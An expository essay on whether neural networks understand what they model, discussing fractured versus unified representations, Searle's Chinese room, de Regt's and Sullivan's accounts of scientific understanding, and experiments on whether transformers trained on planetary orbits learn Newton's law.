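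In the bred network's internal pictures, left-right symmetry appears early and lasts through the layers, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network's pictures, most units show irregular patches, and the two halves of the skull don't match until the final output. Kumar and colleagues then changed single weights. In the bred network, changing one weight opened and closed the mouth, and changing another made the skull wink. In the trained network, every weight they changed only distorted the picture. They call the trained network's organisation a "fractured entangled representation", because it handles one regularity in several disconnected places and mixes up features that should be independent. They call the opposite a "unified factored representation".

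*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) illustrates the difference with a simpler case. The function |x| removes the minus sign from a number, so 2 and −2 both give 2. A unified network computes |x| once and multiplies it by a single weight, while a fractured network uses separate weights for positive and negative numbers. If every weight is 1, the two networks agree on every input. But after one weight is raised to 1.5, the unified network gives 3 for both 2 and −2, while the fractured one might give 3 for 2 and still give 2 for −2.

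Freeborn's stability test cannot distinguish the two skull networks by changing the input, because they give practically the same output for every pixel. Only something like compression could distinguish them. Kumar and colleagues say that the bred network knows the skull is symmetrical and call the trained one an "imposter". A critic could answer that the extra knowledge makes no difference, since both networks draw a symmetrical skull and always will. That is a reasonable objection for a model that never changes and has already received every possible input, but most models receive new inputs and many are trained further.

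Further training does reveal the difference. Lehman and Stanley repeatedly trained networks on part of their domain, towards a variation of the original pattern and then back, and checked how well the networks retained the rest. Unified networks forgot substantially less than fractured ones, both for |x| and for pictures. The advantage depended on the new pattern suiting the network's organisation, and too big a step could break even a unified network.

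Another objection to the skull comparison is that the trained network's order might show only in combinations of units, not in single ones. Kumar and colleagues examined combinations and still found disorder. Changing many weights at once in random directions also spoiled the trained network's skull but not the bred network's. A further objection is that training on many skulls might force a network to discover symmetry. Kumar and colleagues accept that this could happen, and that grokking might be an example, but doubt that it helps where data are scarce.

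A further objection is that the bred skull is an unfair standard. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, point out that people curated the process that produced Picbreeder's pictures. When they kept the bred network's sparse wiring, reset its other weights and trained it with gradient descent, it regained some of the symmetry. They also got tidier networks by removing units that duplicated one another, which in one case cut the number of weights from 5,477 to 343. The best number of layers was different for each picture. So gradient descent doesn't always produce a disorganized network, but in these experiments it needed a good deal of help, and even then the result was only partly unified.

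Sheppard and colleagues, who include Lehman and Stanley, have since found another way to make networks tidier. They train a second network to compress the internal activity of the first, and reward the first for being easy to compress. This produced a more regular network for a butterfly picture. On division modulo 97, it also cut the number of steps a transformer needed for grokking by a factor of about 12, compared with weight decay alone. Kumar and colleagues had suggested that tidy networks might require an open-ended search like Picbreeder's, but a suitable objective now seems able to produce some of the same tidiness.

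It is less clear how much of this carries over to large models. Kumar and colleagues found that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. They tried each question only three times, and GPT-4 does not make the mistake. GPT-4 could have one method for all objects or enough separate methods to cover them, and its correct answers are consistent with either. Kumar and colleagues also cite an analysis of Othello-GPT that found many narrow rules about particular squares where a person would use one general rule. The probes had shown that the model tracks the board, but not that it does so in a unified way.

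The skull does show that how a network is made can affect its internal structure, even when the behaviour is the same. In the bred network's ancestry, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th steps, long before anything looked like a skull, and later pictures inherited it. The breeding algorithm was probably not enough on its own to produce the tidy structure. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the same kind of algorithm, set to copy a finished picture, produced bloated networks. They think it mattered that people were free to follow whatever looked interesting, and people tend to like symmetry. If so, the tidy structure comes partly from human taste, although no visitor to the site designed it or could have written down the weights.

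Lehman and Stanley also trained new networks with an extra objective that passed on the internal organisation of unified ones, and these forgot less too, though they had never gone through the original process. The structure left behind by that process helped them, and gradient descent could copy it once somebody had an example. The earlier result therefore favours the view that history decides less than it might seem to.

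## The view that models are instruments and people do the understanding

Some philosophers would say that a weather network understands nothing, even if researchers found a tidy model of the atmosphere inside it, with separate units for humidity, pressure and wind. On their view, the network is an instrument, like a barometer, that helps people understand the weather. One argument is that understanding needs a subject, someone to whom the symbols mean something. Another comes from the philosophy of science, where many people think of understanding as something scientists achieve by using theories and models. The two arguments often lead to the same conclusion about neural networks, but they have different implications for what would have to change before a network could be said to understand.

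### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) was responding to researchers who held that programs that answer questions about stories literally understand what they read. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate it, the program answers no, although that isn't in the story.

John Searle, a philosopher who knew no Chinese, imagines himself in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing. He follows an English rulebook to work out which characters to send out in response to which others, and he recognises them only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story and another batch questions, and they call what he sends out answers. The rulebook is so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand Chinese. He has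 done everything a computer would do if it ran the rulebook as a program, so Searle concludes that the computer wouldn't understand Chinese either.

Someone in the same room could also do the heated-rod calculation. They would receive three numbers, multiply them by 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and pass out the total, without ever learning that the numbers are temperatures. Doing the same for a network with a million weights would only take longer. At ten seconds per multiplication, one forecast would take nearly four months without sleep.

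Searle thinks that any meaning a computer's symbols seem to have is in the minds of the people who program and use it. This is the distinction between derived and original content, though he doesn't use those terms. Dennett replied that human content is derived too. *Searle*, Southern Illinois University Edwardsville's outline of a later essay, gives the argument as premises: programs are purely formal, minds have contents, and form alone can't supply content because the same formal system can be interpreted in endless ways. The rod's weights, for example, suit more than one physical process.

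### The systems reply

The best-known objection is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the stored characters and his notes, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise all of it, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Some people reply that the man now contains two systems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle answers that the English system knows the story is about hamburgers, while the Chinese system has only rules about shapes. He thinks the only reason to credit the Chinese system with understanding is that it gives good answers, and whether good answers are enough is the point in dispute. He adds that a stomach can also be described as processing information, so the same reasoning would imply that stomachs understand things.

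According to a letter in The New York Review of Books, Searle's talk of a person and "bits of paper" obscures the point of the reply, which is a distinction between levels. Nobody expects a single neuron to understand English, and the man's ignorance may be just as irrelevant to what the whole process does. Searle also infers that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing inside him does. This inference is weaker than it looks, because a part of a person can have an ability that the whole person lacks. A person's immune system, for example, can respond differently to two strains of flu that the person can't tell apart. The man's ignorance therefore can't settle whether the memorised system understands Chinese.

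Unlike the story program, a weather network takes in many numbers that come originally from thermometers and satellites. Searle considers a similar case, in which some of the characters that reach the man in the room come from a robot's camera and some of those he sends out move its arms. Searle thinks the connection adds no understanding, because the man doesn't know about it. Dretske would probably object that the man's knowledge is irrelevant, since Dretske holds that a state gets its content from what it indicates and how it came to have its effects.

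Searle also argues that we shouldn't expect a computer simulation of understanding to understand, since a simulated rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet. But a computer that simulates a pocket calculator does add. The comparison supports his conclusion only if understanding is more like rain than like addition, which is what people disagree about.

### A network that finds a critical temperature

*Deep Learning in Classical and Quantum Physics* (Heightman and Płodzień, 2025), a set of lecture notes for graduate students, applies the Chinese room to a network that the notes have just shown how to train. The network deals with the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down. Neighbouring magnets tend to line up, and heat disturbs them. In the model's units, the exact solution for a very large grid gives an average alignment of about 0.91 at a temperature of 2. The alignment vanishes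 at the critical temperature of about 2.269, which is exactly 2/ln(1 + √2).

Heightman and Płodzień trained a network to classify 50-by-50 grids of magnets as ordered or disordered. They used only grids from temperatures below 1.5 and above 3, so the training data contained nothing near the transition. When they tested the network across the whole temperature range, its confidence was lowest at 2.26, very close to the actual transition temperature.

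They deny that the network understands phase transitions, since it manipulates numbers the way the man in Searle's Chinese room manipulates characters. They grant that networks can handle cases outside their training data and that nobody has a clear definition of consciousness, but they regard deep learning as another tool in physics.

People did much of the work. They labelled the grids, left out the middle temperatures and knew that a dip in confidence would mark the transition, while the network only produced two probabilities for each grid. But the Chinese room argument doesn't show this. It would apply equally to a program that derived the exact solution and proved it correct, since a patient man could follow that program's steps too.

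Apart from whether the network understands, Heightman and Płodzień also ask whether the physicists gained any insight. In this case, the physicists already knew the answer. But for most systems nobody knows which quantity distinguishes the phases, and Heightman and Płodzień suggest that a network could reveal that something happens around a certain temperature. Physicists could then investigate and come to understand the transition, whether or not the network understands anything by Searle's standard.

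### Seeing what a theory implies

The philosopher Henk de Regt has developed a general criterion for when scientists gain that kind of insight. He explains in Brain Inspired's *BI 225 Henk De Regt* (2025) that he got the idea from a dispute among physicists in the 1920s. Erwin Schrödinger complained that Werner Heisenberg's quantum theory was unintelligible because nobody could picture what it described. Heisenberg defined understanding in a way that didn't require a picture, and de Regt based his criterion on that definition.

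*Understanding Scientific Understanding*, a review of de Regt's 2017 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, quotes the criterion that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic qualitative consequences "without performing exact calculations". To understand a phenomenon, they also need an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and is consistent. Whether a theory is intelligible depends partly on the scientists' skills, so an expert may understand a phenomenon using a theory that is useless to a beginner.

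Suppose water flows at 2 metres per second along a level pipe that narrows to half its area. An engineer knows straight away that the water must speed up, because the same amount has to get through every second. Something must push it to make it go faster, so the pressure must be higher in the wide part than in the narrow part. The calculation, if we ignore friction, only supplies the size of the difference:

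pressure drop = ½ × density × (new speed² − old speed²) = ½ × 1000 × (16 − 4) = 6,000 pascals,

or about 6% of atmospheric pressure.

A fluid solver reaches a figure like this by calculating pressures and velocities cell by cell, without ever deriving that the pressure has to fall. If a programmer gets a sign wrong, the solver may output a rise, and the engineer will know that the program contains a mistake. So on de Regt's account it is natural to say that the engineer understands the flow with the help of the theory, and that the solver supplies the numbers.

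But the criterion can't prove that the solver lacks understanding. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out, de Regt gives only a sufficient condition, so a theory might be intelligible in some other way. Another concern in the review is that a made-up story could meet the criterion. For example, many people have learned that air passing over the top of a wing has further to go and must move faster to rejoin the air below. This story makes it easy to see that the wing will lift, but it is false, because the air over the top reaches the back edge first.

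It is also unclear what the criterion implies about machines that don't work like solvers. A network trained on thousands of pipes could estimate the pressure drop without solving the fluid equations, but it wouldn't be deriving its estimate from a theory. A language model can explain why the pressure falls. De Regt's account doesn't require conscious awareness, and Radboud University's *New publication on Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Understanding* describes a common benchmark for people and machines that he and three colleagues have proposed. The benchmark includes questions about what would happen if things were different. De Regt told Brain Inspired that he was "still hesitant" to call a machine's success real understanding. He may be right, but his criterion alone doesn't give him a reason to hesitate.

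### Why people trust a simulation

Simulating a flow doesn't by itself explain it. An engineer who simulates a noisy jet gets an enormous file of pressures and velocities, but still has to work out which part of the flow makes the noise. Nobody can check all the arithmetic either. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls such a process epistemically opaque, meaning that the people who rely on it don't know everything that bears on whether its results are justified. Flow solvers were opaque in this sense long before anyone trained a neural network to replace them.

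People trust solvers anyway, partly because experiments support the equations independently of any program. Theory also predicts how the numerical error should shrink. For the heated rod, halving the spacing and quartering the time step should cut the error to about a quarter, and if it doesn't, there is probably a bug. Finally, engineers compare the results with measurements, which is often the only one of these checks they have for a trained network.

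Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the usual obstacle to gaining understanding from a neural network is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the network's opacity. She starts with a model that the economist Thomas Schelling built to study segregation, using two kinds of coins on a chequerboard. A coin moves if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind, so a coin with eight neighbours stays if five are of the other kind but moves if six are. Even under this fairly tolerant rule, the coins end up in segregated areas.

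People can learn from this coin model of segregation without following every coin or knowing what language a computer version is written in. But at first the model explained only how segregation could arise from individual preferences. To explain actual cities, social scientists needed evidence from outside the model that people really move for this reason, and some limited evidence arrived years later.

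Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque. One identifies melanoma from photographs of skin. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so she thinks the network can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy. Its makers trained it mostly on white skin, however, and it is unreliable on other skin. Another network, Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records. It did surprisingly badly on uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups. That suggests it partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests, not only the course of the disease.

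The third network predicted sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Given five photographs each of a gay and a straight person, it correctly identified which was which 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. The researchers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth affect both sexual orientation and facial features. But they also noted that the network picked up grooming and the conventions of dating photographs, which are unrelated to those hormones. Sullivan concludes that the network, however accurate, gives no understanding of where sexual orientation comes from.

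The comparison makes a good case that opacity isn't the whole problem. It is less clear how much understanding comes from the melanoma network, since doctors had most of the relevant evidence before anyone trained it. Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, argues that Sullivan overstates how much such models explain. Jensen uses "mechanism uncertainty" to describe cases where a network has found a real dependency but nobody knows the causes behind it. She compares networks to phenomenological models, which describe a regularity but not its cause. For example, a tide formula fitted to a century of harbour records is firmly connected to the tides, but someone could use it for years without learning that the Moon affects them.

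Jensen's diagnosis seems to fit Deep Patient better. More tests on new patients could show that its predictions are reliable, but doctors would still want to know why certain records go with certain diseases. Sullivan could count research into that question as part of the missing link, and then the disagreement would be partly about what the link includes.

Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2025), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, also compare networks with phenomenological models, and argue that people build networks mostly without using the theory of the domain. This can't be true of every model, since whoever gave the rod program three neighbouring temperatures was relying on physics. But where it is true, it counts against the idea that the makers must understand the domain if the model doesn't. A team that knew little about skin could train a good melanoma network, and perhaps nobody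 involved would understand melanoma.

### Replacing the solver

When engineers can train a network to do a solver's job, they still have to decide whether to do so. Medicine adopted machine learning early partly because it had few equations to use instead, whereas fluid mechanics has very good ones.

The main attraction of a trained network is that it can estimate a flow much faster than many solvers, which matters to a designer who wants to compare thousands of shapes. Most practical solvers also depart from pure theory, because they contain approximate formulas for turbulence that have their own faults. For example, the original Smagorinsky model, a standard formula from 1963, breaks some of the symmetries of the Navier–Stokes equations. An engineer can train a network to replace only the turbulence formula and keep the rest of the solver.

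A good solver's numerical error keeps shrinking as the engineer refines the grid, while a network's error usually levels off. The solver's equations also apply to shapes that nobody has tried, for which a network may need new training. The equations give the same forces whether a flow is viewed from the laboratory or from a passing train. A network trained only on the laboratory view may not, unless people build this symmetry into its architecture or vary the data, in which case they are supplying the physics again. Speed comparisons can also mislead unless they hold accuracy equal and include the computing time needed to produce the training data, which often come from a solver.

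An engineer can also use a solver to find out what friction does in a flow, by deleting the friction term and running the program again. A typical network has no friction parameter to switch off. If models are instruments, the solver never understood anything, so replacing it with a network destroys no understanding in the machine, but it may take away a good way for the engineer to gain some. De Regt's criterion gives her a reason to keep the equations beside the network. Sullivan's argument suggests that she could also learn from the network alone, given enough evidence connecting it to real flows.

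### What an instrument would have to lack

Being used as a tool doesn't rule out understanding. Some of the people who once did calculations for observatories understood astronomy very well. Stuart, in *Pragmatic Understanding and AI*, argues that AI can promote one kind of understanding as a tool or a collaborator but can't have that understanding itself. Chen, Grimm and colleagues are more willing to credit machines with understanding. In their 2026 review, *Machine understanding*, they say that image recognition systems appear to have some understanding of objects and scenes. Anyone who sides with Stuart has to say what machines are missing.

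If models fail to understand because they lack consciousness, it doesn't matter that people built the training pipeline. A weather network that came about by chance would have no makers and no training, but it would be no more conscious than an ordinary network with the same parameters. Searle also thinks that people could build a machine that understands, if they duplicated the relevant causal powers of the brain. So his argument doesn't support the claim that a network fails to understand because people designed the process that produced it. His argument also applies equally to a network that has memorised its training data and one that has learned a general rule, so someone who accepts it will need a word other than "understanding" for the difference between them.

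If models lack explanation, the view is easier to test. Imagine a forecasting network joined to a language model, which reports that heavy rain is coming because moist sea air will rise over the hills. The explanation might have nothing to do with how the network reached its forecast, so researchers could flatten the hills in the input and see whether the predicted rainfall drops by about the right amount. The language model might also be repeating a textbook sentence, so they could ask it what would happen with drier air or a lower ridge. Finally, the explanation might be wrong about the atmosphere, which they could check using the evidence that Sullivan and Jensen want.

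A human forecaster could fail any of these checks too. If the combined system passed them all, someone could still object that it doesn't grasp its own explanation. But if it gives correct explanations, uses them to forecast and adapts them to new cases, anyone who asks for more is asking, as Searle did, for a mind to which the words mean something, rather than for an explanation. No forecast could satisfy that demand, however well the system explained it.

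## How far the makers' choices decide what a network learns about orbits

In the early seventeenth century Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. That was enough to predict where the planets would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force,

F = G m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the Sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's theory also answers many questions that Kepler's can't, such as why the sea has tides.

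Orbits make a good test case for neural networks because researchers can simulate as many as they like, know exactly which law produced them, and change one design choice at a time. If a network trained only to predict positions came to contain Newton's law, that would be good evidence that it had learned something its makers hadn't built in. So far, whether researchers find the law in a network seems to depend heavily on design choices that look minor, and on how they look for it.

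### A good predictor with strange forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer to predict the next positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave the network every position as a pair of bin numbers. The network had 109 million parameters, about as many as the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and was trained on 20 billion tokens (units of input).

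The network's average squared error when predicting the planet's position one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a program that assumes the planet stays where it is. At a hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the network would use Newton's physics in a different task. They fine-tuned it (trained it further on a small set of new examples) to predict forces instead of positions, using the orbits of the eight planets in our solar system. They supplied 1% of the forces, and the network predicted the rest badly.

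They also fine-tuned it on thousands of other simulated systems to predict only the strength of the force. To find out what law its answers followed, they used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of the network's answers led to five different formulas. One of them was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)),

which doesn't contain the distance at all. Under Newton's law, doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter, but in this formula it makes no difference. For comparison, the researchers gave a simple program the true masses, positions and velocities, and let it base each answer on the two most similar training examples. Its answers led the search to Newton's law all five times.

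The examples contained enough information for a learner that already had the right quantities. The strange formulas are weaker evidence, because a search of this kind returns a formula even when the numbers follow no simple law, and all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network. Vafa and colleagues say that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. It may equally have been making poor guesses without any law of force, which the search then fitted in five different ways.

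### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one quantity, so Vafa and colleagues also designed a more general test, called an inductive bias probe. Unlike an ordinary probe, which leaves the network unchanged, this one fine-tunes the whole network many times on small, made-up tasks. Each task has so few examples that the network has to fill in gaps, and how it fills them shows which situations it treats as alike.

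The researchers' smallest example is a line with five positions. A sequence of moves starts at position 1, and each move is a step right, a step left or a pause. The sequence "right" ends at position 2, and so does "right, right, left". They trained a network to predict the next move in such sequences. Then they labelled each of the five positions 0 or 1 at random, fine-tuned the network on 100 labelled examples, and looked at its answers for new sequences. They repeated this with 100 sets of random labels.

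If the network's learning is organised around position, it should give the same answer for sequences that end at the same position, which the researchers call respecting state. As the labels change, it should also often give different answers for sequences that end at different positions, which they call distinguishing state. A network that answered 1 to everything would respect state perfectly but fail to distinguish it. Both properties are scored on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what an uninformative model would get.

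The transformer scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a running memory, scored 0.78 and 0.92. The two networks looked equally good at the original task, since the next move each rated most likely was always legal, but they had learned to generalise in quite different ways.

In the orbit version, the state consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and the made-up tasks are simple functions of these. The network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

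The results for Othello are harder to interpret. A transformer trained on 20 million games nearly always rated a legal move highest, but it scored only 0.70 and 0.62 on the two measures. A transformer that began the same small tasks with random parameters scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by this test training on games had not helped. But when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned both networks to predict which colour had more pieces on the board, the one trained on games was right 96% of the time and the other 75%. That network must have learned something useful about the board from the games.

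Vafa and colleagues have a plausible explanation for part of this. Two different boards can allow the same legal moves, and the networks were more likely to treat such boards as alike. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves. It seems to have retained what the training task required and represented the rest less accurately. This is in some tension with the probes of Othello-GPT, which read nearly every square correctly, but a network can contain information that it doesn't rely on when it learns something new.

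### Whether the test damages what it measures

Fine-tuning changes a network's parameters, so it might also erase the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that this happened in the orbit experiment. They repeated it but kept the trained network's parameters fixed and used a linear probe, which can only take a weighted sum of the network's internal activity. On 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits, the probe's estimates of the force had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. The correlation was only 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw positions, so the network's processing contributed to the accuracy. After full fine-tuning, the correlation between the network's answers and the true force was 0.05.

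Internò and colleagues also found that the units that had changed most had lost information about the planet's speed and its distance from the star, but kept information about mass. Every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass as the Sun, and they think such narrow data allowed the network to rely on shortcuts. This criticism applies to the test on our own solar system, where all eight planets share one star. It applies less well to the larger test, because Vafa and colleagues describe sampling stars of many different masses for it, and the network still failed.

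Internò and colleagues didn't recover Newton's law exactly either. The formula they extracted from their probe's output contains a 1/r² term plus an extra expression involving distance and the star's mass.

Both results can be true, because the two groups measured different things. One tested whether the force is available inside the network, and the other tested whether the network uses it when learning a new task from a few examples. But the reply does undercut the argument that a network that gives bad forces after fine-tuning had no trace of Newton's law before it. Vafa put the claim modestly in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, saying that the team was asking whether models had so far made the leap from prediction to a world model, not whether they could.

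Intervening on the network would be more informative than either test. Researchers could increase the force value that the probe reads inside the network and see whether the next predicted position shifts towards the star. Similarly, editing Othello-GPT's internal representation of a square changed its predicted moves accordingly.

### Three changes to the design

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) accepted that the original network had not learned Newton's physics and asked which of its makers' choices were responsible.

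They started with the bins, each about two million kilometres wide. The network receives each bin as an arbitrary symbol with a random list of numbers attached, so before training, two neighbouring bins are as unrelated as two on opposite sides of the star. In the network that Vafa and colleagues released, these lists had become only partly orderly. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from them with an R² of about 0.86, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than guessing the average. A circular orbit plotted from these lists breaks up into four fuzzy clouds.

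Liu and colleagues seem to overstate the problem when they call such a poor map a "deal breaker" because the force can't be calculated without knowing the distance. The lists are only the first stage of the network, which predicted positions very accurately, and Internò and colleagues found that information about force became easier to read in deeper layers.

The obvious alternative is to feed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked worse. Liu and colleagues found that this was because the network receives its own predictions as input in a long forecast, so small errors build up until the planet falls into the star or flies off into space. They added random noise to the past positions during training while keeping the right answers exact, so that the network learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of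 noise, ordinary numbers gave better forecasts than bins for every amount of data they tried.

Even with these two changes, the network did not calculate forces precisely. The third change was to the context, the number of past positions the network receives. A linear probe could recover the force with an R² of about 0.9 when the network received a hundred positions, and about 0.999 when it received only the last two. For the parameters of the ellipse, such as the lengths of its axes and the direction in which it points, the R² was about 0.998 with a hundred positions and 0.9 with two. Liu and colleagues call the network with the longer context Keplerian and the other Newtonian. The Keplerian network made better forecasts, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise than a calculation from two.

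### Why two positions are enough

Let Δt be the time between one recorded position and the next. If Δt is short, a planet's next position is roughly where it is now, plus the distance its velocity carries it, plus a correction for its acceleration:

next ≈ current + velocity × Δt + ½ × acceleration × Δt².

Going back in time reverses the velocity term but not the acceleration term:

previous ≈ current − velocity × Δt + ½ × acceleration × Δt².

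Adding the two lines removes the velocity, and rearranging gives

next ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × Δt².

The last term comes from gravity. Without any force, it vanishes and the planet continues in a straight line, a case Liu examines in *Physics 1 -- Attention can't exactly simulate uniform linear motion*.

Suppose a planet circles its star at a distance of 1, in units where its acceleration towards the star is 1, and the time step Δt is 0.2. If the planet is now at (1, 0), it was at (0.980, −0.199) one step ago. Continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). The acceleration term moves it 0.04 towards the star, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

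One past position would not be enough, because planets can pass through the same point at different velocities. Two are enough if the network can calculate the acceleration from the current position, which it can when every planet orbits the same star. Liu and colleagues' short context works because they also fixed the mass of the star. Vafa and colleagues used stars from half to five times the mass of the Sun, so two positions wouldn't be enough to determine how strongly a particular star pulls, and the network would need at least one more.

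The same equation, turned round, raises a doubt about the probe:

acceleration ≈ (next − 2 × current + previous)/Δt².

A network that correctly predicts a planet's next position from the last two has in effect calculated its acceleration, because the rest of the prediction just continues a straight line. For a given planet, the force is the acceleration times a constant. If some layer holds the two past positions and the predicted one, a linear probe can recover the force along each axis as a weighted sum of those positions. So a high score for these two components is little evidence of anything beyond accurate prediction. The probe also recovered the total strength of the force, which is slightly better evidence because it isn't a weighted sum of positions. With a hundred past positions, the same relation between positions and force holds, but the network can find the next point by continuing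 the ellipse and has less need to keep the previous position available. That could explain why the force was harder to recover.

The probe therefore shows a quantity that the task more or less forced the network to compute. But the network still had to learn from the orbits how the pull weakens with distance. The short context supplied only the assumption that the next position depends on the present state rather than a long history.

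But that idea is a large part of Newton's physics. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew Newton's equations need no more. They say such assumptions need not contain much about the law the network is to learn, and their choice does contain little about the inverse-square law. Yet someone who had never heard of Newton would probably have chosen the context that gave the best forecasts, and would have ended up with the Keplerian network.

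### What the two networks would get wrong

It helps to work out what these two networks ought to do in cases outside their training.

If an asteroid hits the planet and changes its velocity, the two-position network, which uses the force, should predict correctly again as soon as both of its positions come from after the collision. The hundred-position network would still be receiving dozens of points from the old orbit, so its ellipse would probably be wrong for some time.

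If instead the star suddenly loses half its mass, a planet on a circular orbit will escape, because its speed now equals the escape speed. Both networks would still predict that it keeps orbiting. The two-position network has no input for the star's mass, so the old mass is built into its parameters, much as one grid spacing is built into the rod's weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Calling this network "Newtonian" overstates what it has learned, because it can't represent a star with a different mass.

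Liu argues in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* that a Keplerian network shouldn't count as a failure. Like Freeborn, Liu gives the example of catching a ball, and adds that several models of the world can predict the same events equally well. If researchers want a network to learn Newton's laws, they could train it on a wider range of problems. Continuing an ellipse doesn't help predict chaotic motion, for example, whereas Newton's laws cover both elliptical orbits and chaotic motion. This seems right, and it means the choice of training tasks may matter as much as the architecture, since an objective of only predicting orbits doesn't favour Newton's laws over Kepler's.

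### Adding physics as a lesson

A network's makers can also push it towards physics without changing its forecasting task. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the bins and the original task of predicting the next position, but also trained their network to predict each planet's angular momentum. For a planet of fixed mass, this measures how fast the line from the star to the planet sweeps out area, a rate Kepler found to be constant along an orbit. The researchers ignored the angular momentum output when they made forecasts.

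Averaged over five training runs, the squared error was 0.86 for the plain network and 0.14 for the version with angular momentum, in units of the squared distance between the Earth and the Sun. Some of the gain may have come from extra information rather than from the physics, because angular momentum depends on masses and velocities that the plain network never received. When Christou and colleagues gave both versions the masses and velocities as inputs, the error was 0.23 for the plain network and 0.14 for the version with angular momentum, which had the lower error in only three of the five comparisons.

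Other additions had mixed results. A component that calculated with the bodies' relative positions and motions gave the best forecasts in the ordinary test, but its forecasts kept angular momentum less constant than those of the network it improved on. Using positions relative to the star, and also training the network on how its internal activity should change from one moment to the next, made it easier to fine-tune the network to predict forces. The average agreement in direction rose from 0.34 to 0.54, where 1 would be perfect, though this comes from a single training run. The makers' choices clearly affect what a network learns, but adding a physical quantity to the training doesn't guarantee that the network learns the physics.

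### Tycho Brahe's Mars

Freeborn comes closer to what Kepler did. He imagines an inventor presenting a mechanical neural network to Kepler's patron, Emperor Rudolf II, and trains a modern network on some of the observations Kepler used. The astronomer Tycho Brahe had recorded the position of Mars over many years. Freeborn's data include twelve oppositions, when Mars stands opposite the Sun as seen from Earth, and ten other sightings.

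One version of the network takes a date and returns two angles that give the position of Mars in the sky. It draws a smooth curve through the observations and captures some real regularities, including the periods when Mars seems to move backwards. But it only relates dates to angles, so nobody could read the shape of Mars's orbit around the Sun from it.

In the other version, Freeborn built in Kepler's geometry, so Mars travels around the Sun on an ellipse and the line between them sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The program places Mars and the Earth in space, calculates the direction from one to the other, and converts that into the two angles. Training only has to find a few numbers, such as the period and the orientation of the ellipse. It found a period of 687.05 days and an eccentricity of 0.096. The modern values are about 687 days and 0.093.

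Eccentricity measures how far an ellipse departs from a circle, which has an eccentricity of zero. At 0.096 the orbit is less than half a percent narrower than it is long, although the Sun sits nearly a tenth of the way from the centre to the far end. The departure from a circle is therefore easy to miss, and recovering it from a small set of sixteenth-century sightings is a respectable result. However, Freeborn's network could not have found anything except an ellipse. (A circle counts as one, so the data did at least rule that out.)

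### Parameters and scaffold

Freeborn asks how much credit should go to the learned parameters and how much to the hand-built scaffold around them. One answer is that the scaffold deserves nearly all of it, because someone who already knew that planets move in ellipses wrote that into the program, and the data set only a few remaining values. Chollet would say that the program's skill comes from priors people built into it.

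His other answer is that science always works like this. Kepler considered only a limited range of simple geometrical shapes, and we still say he discovered that planets move in ellipses. If a restricted search disqualified the network, it would seem to disqualify Kepler too.

The comparison is partly fair, but Kepler also changed which shapes he would consider. Astronomers had built planetary models from circles for about two thousand years, and Kepler began with circles too. He gave them up after his best attempt disagreed with Brahe's observations by eight arcminutes, about a quarter of the width of the full Moon. Freeborn's program can only fit ellipses. If the observations had come from a comet leaving the solar system, training would have returned the closest-fitting ellipse, and only a person looking at the errors would have known to try another shape.

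There may be no exact way to divide the credit between the scaffold and the data, because neither would have produced the result alone. But researchers can hold one fixed and vary the other. Brahe's data with a different scaffold gave no eccentricity, so the scaffold was necessary. The same scaffold with observations of another planet should give a different eccentricity, so the figure of 0.096 came from the data. Liu and colleagues' experiments work the same way. The context length determined whether the network would contain forces or ellipses, and the orbits determined the details.

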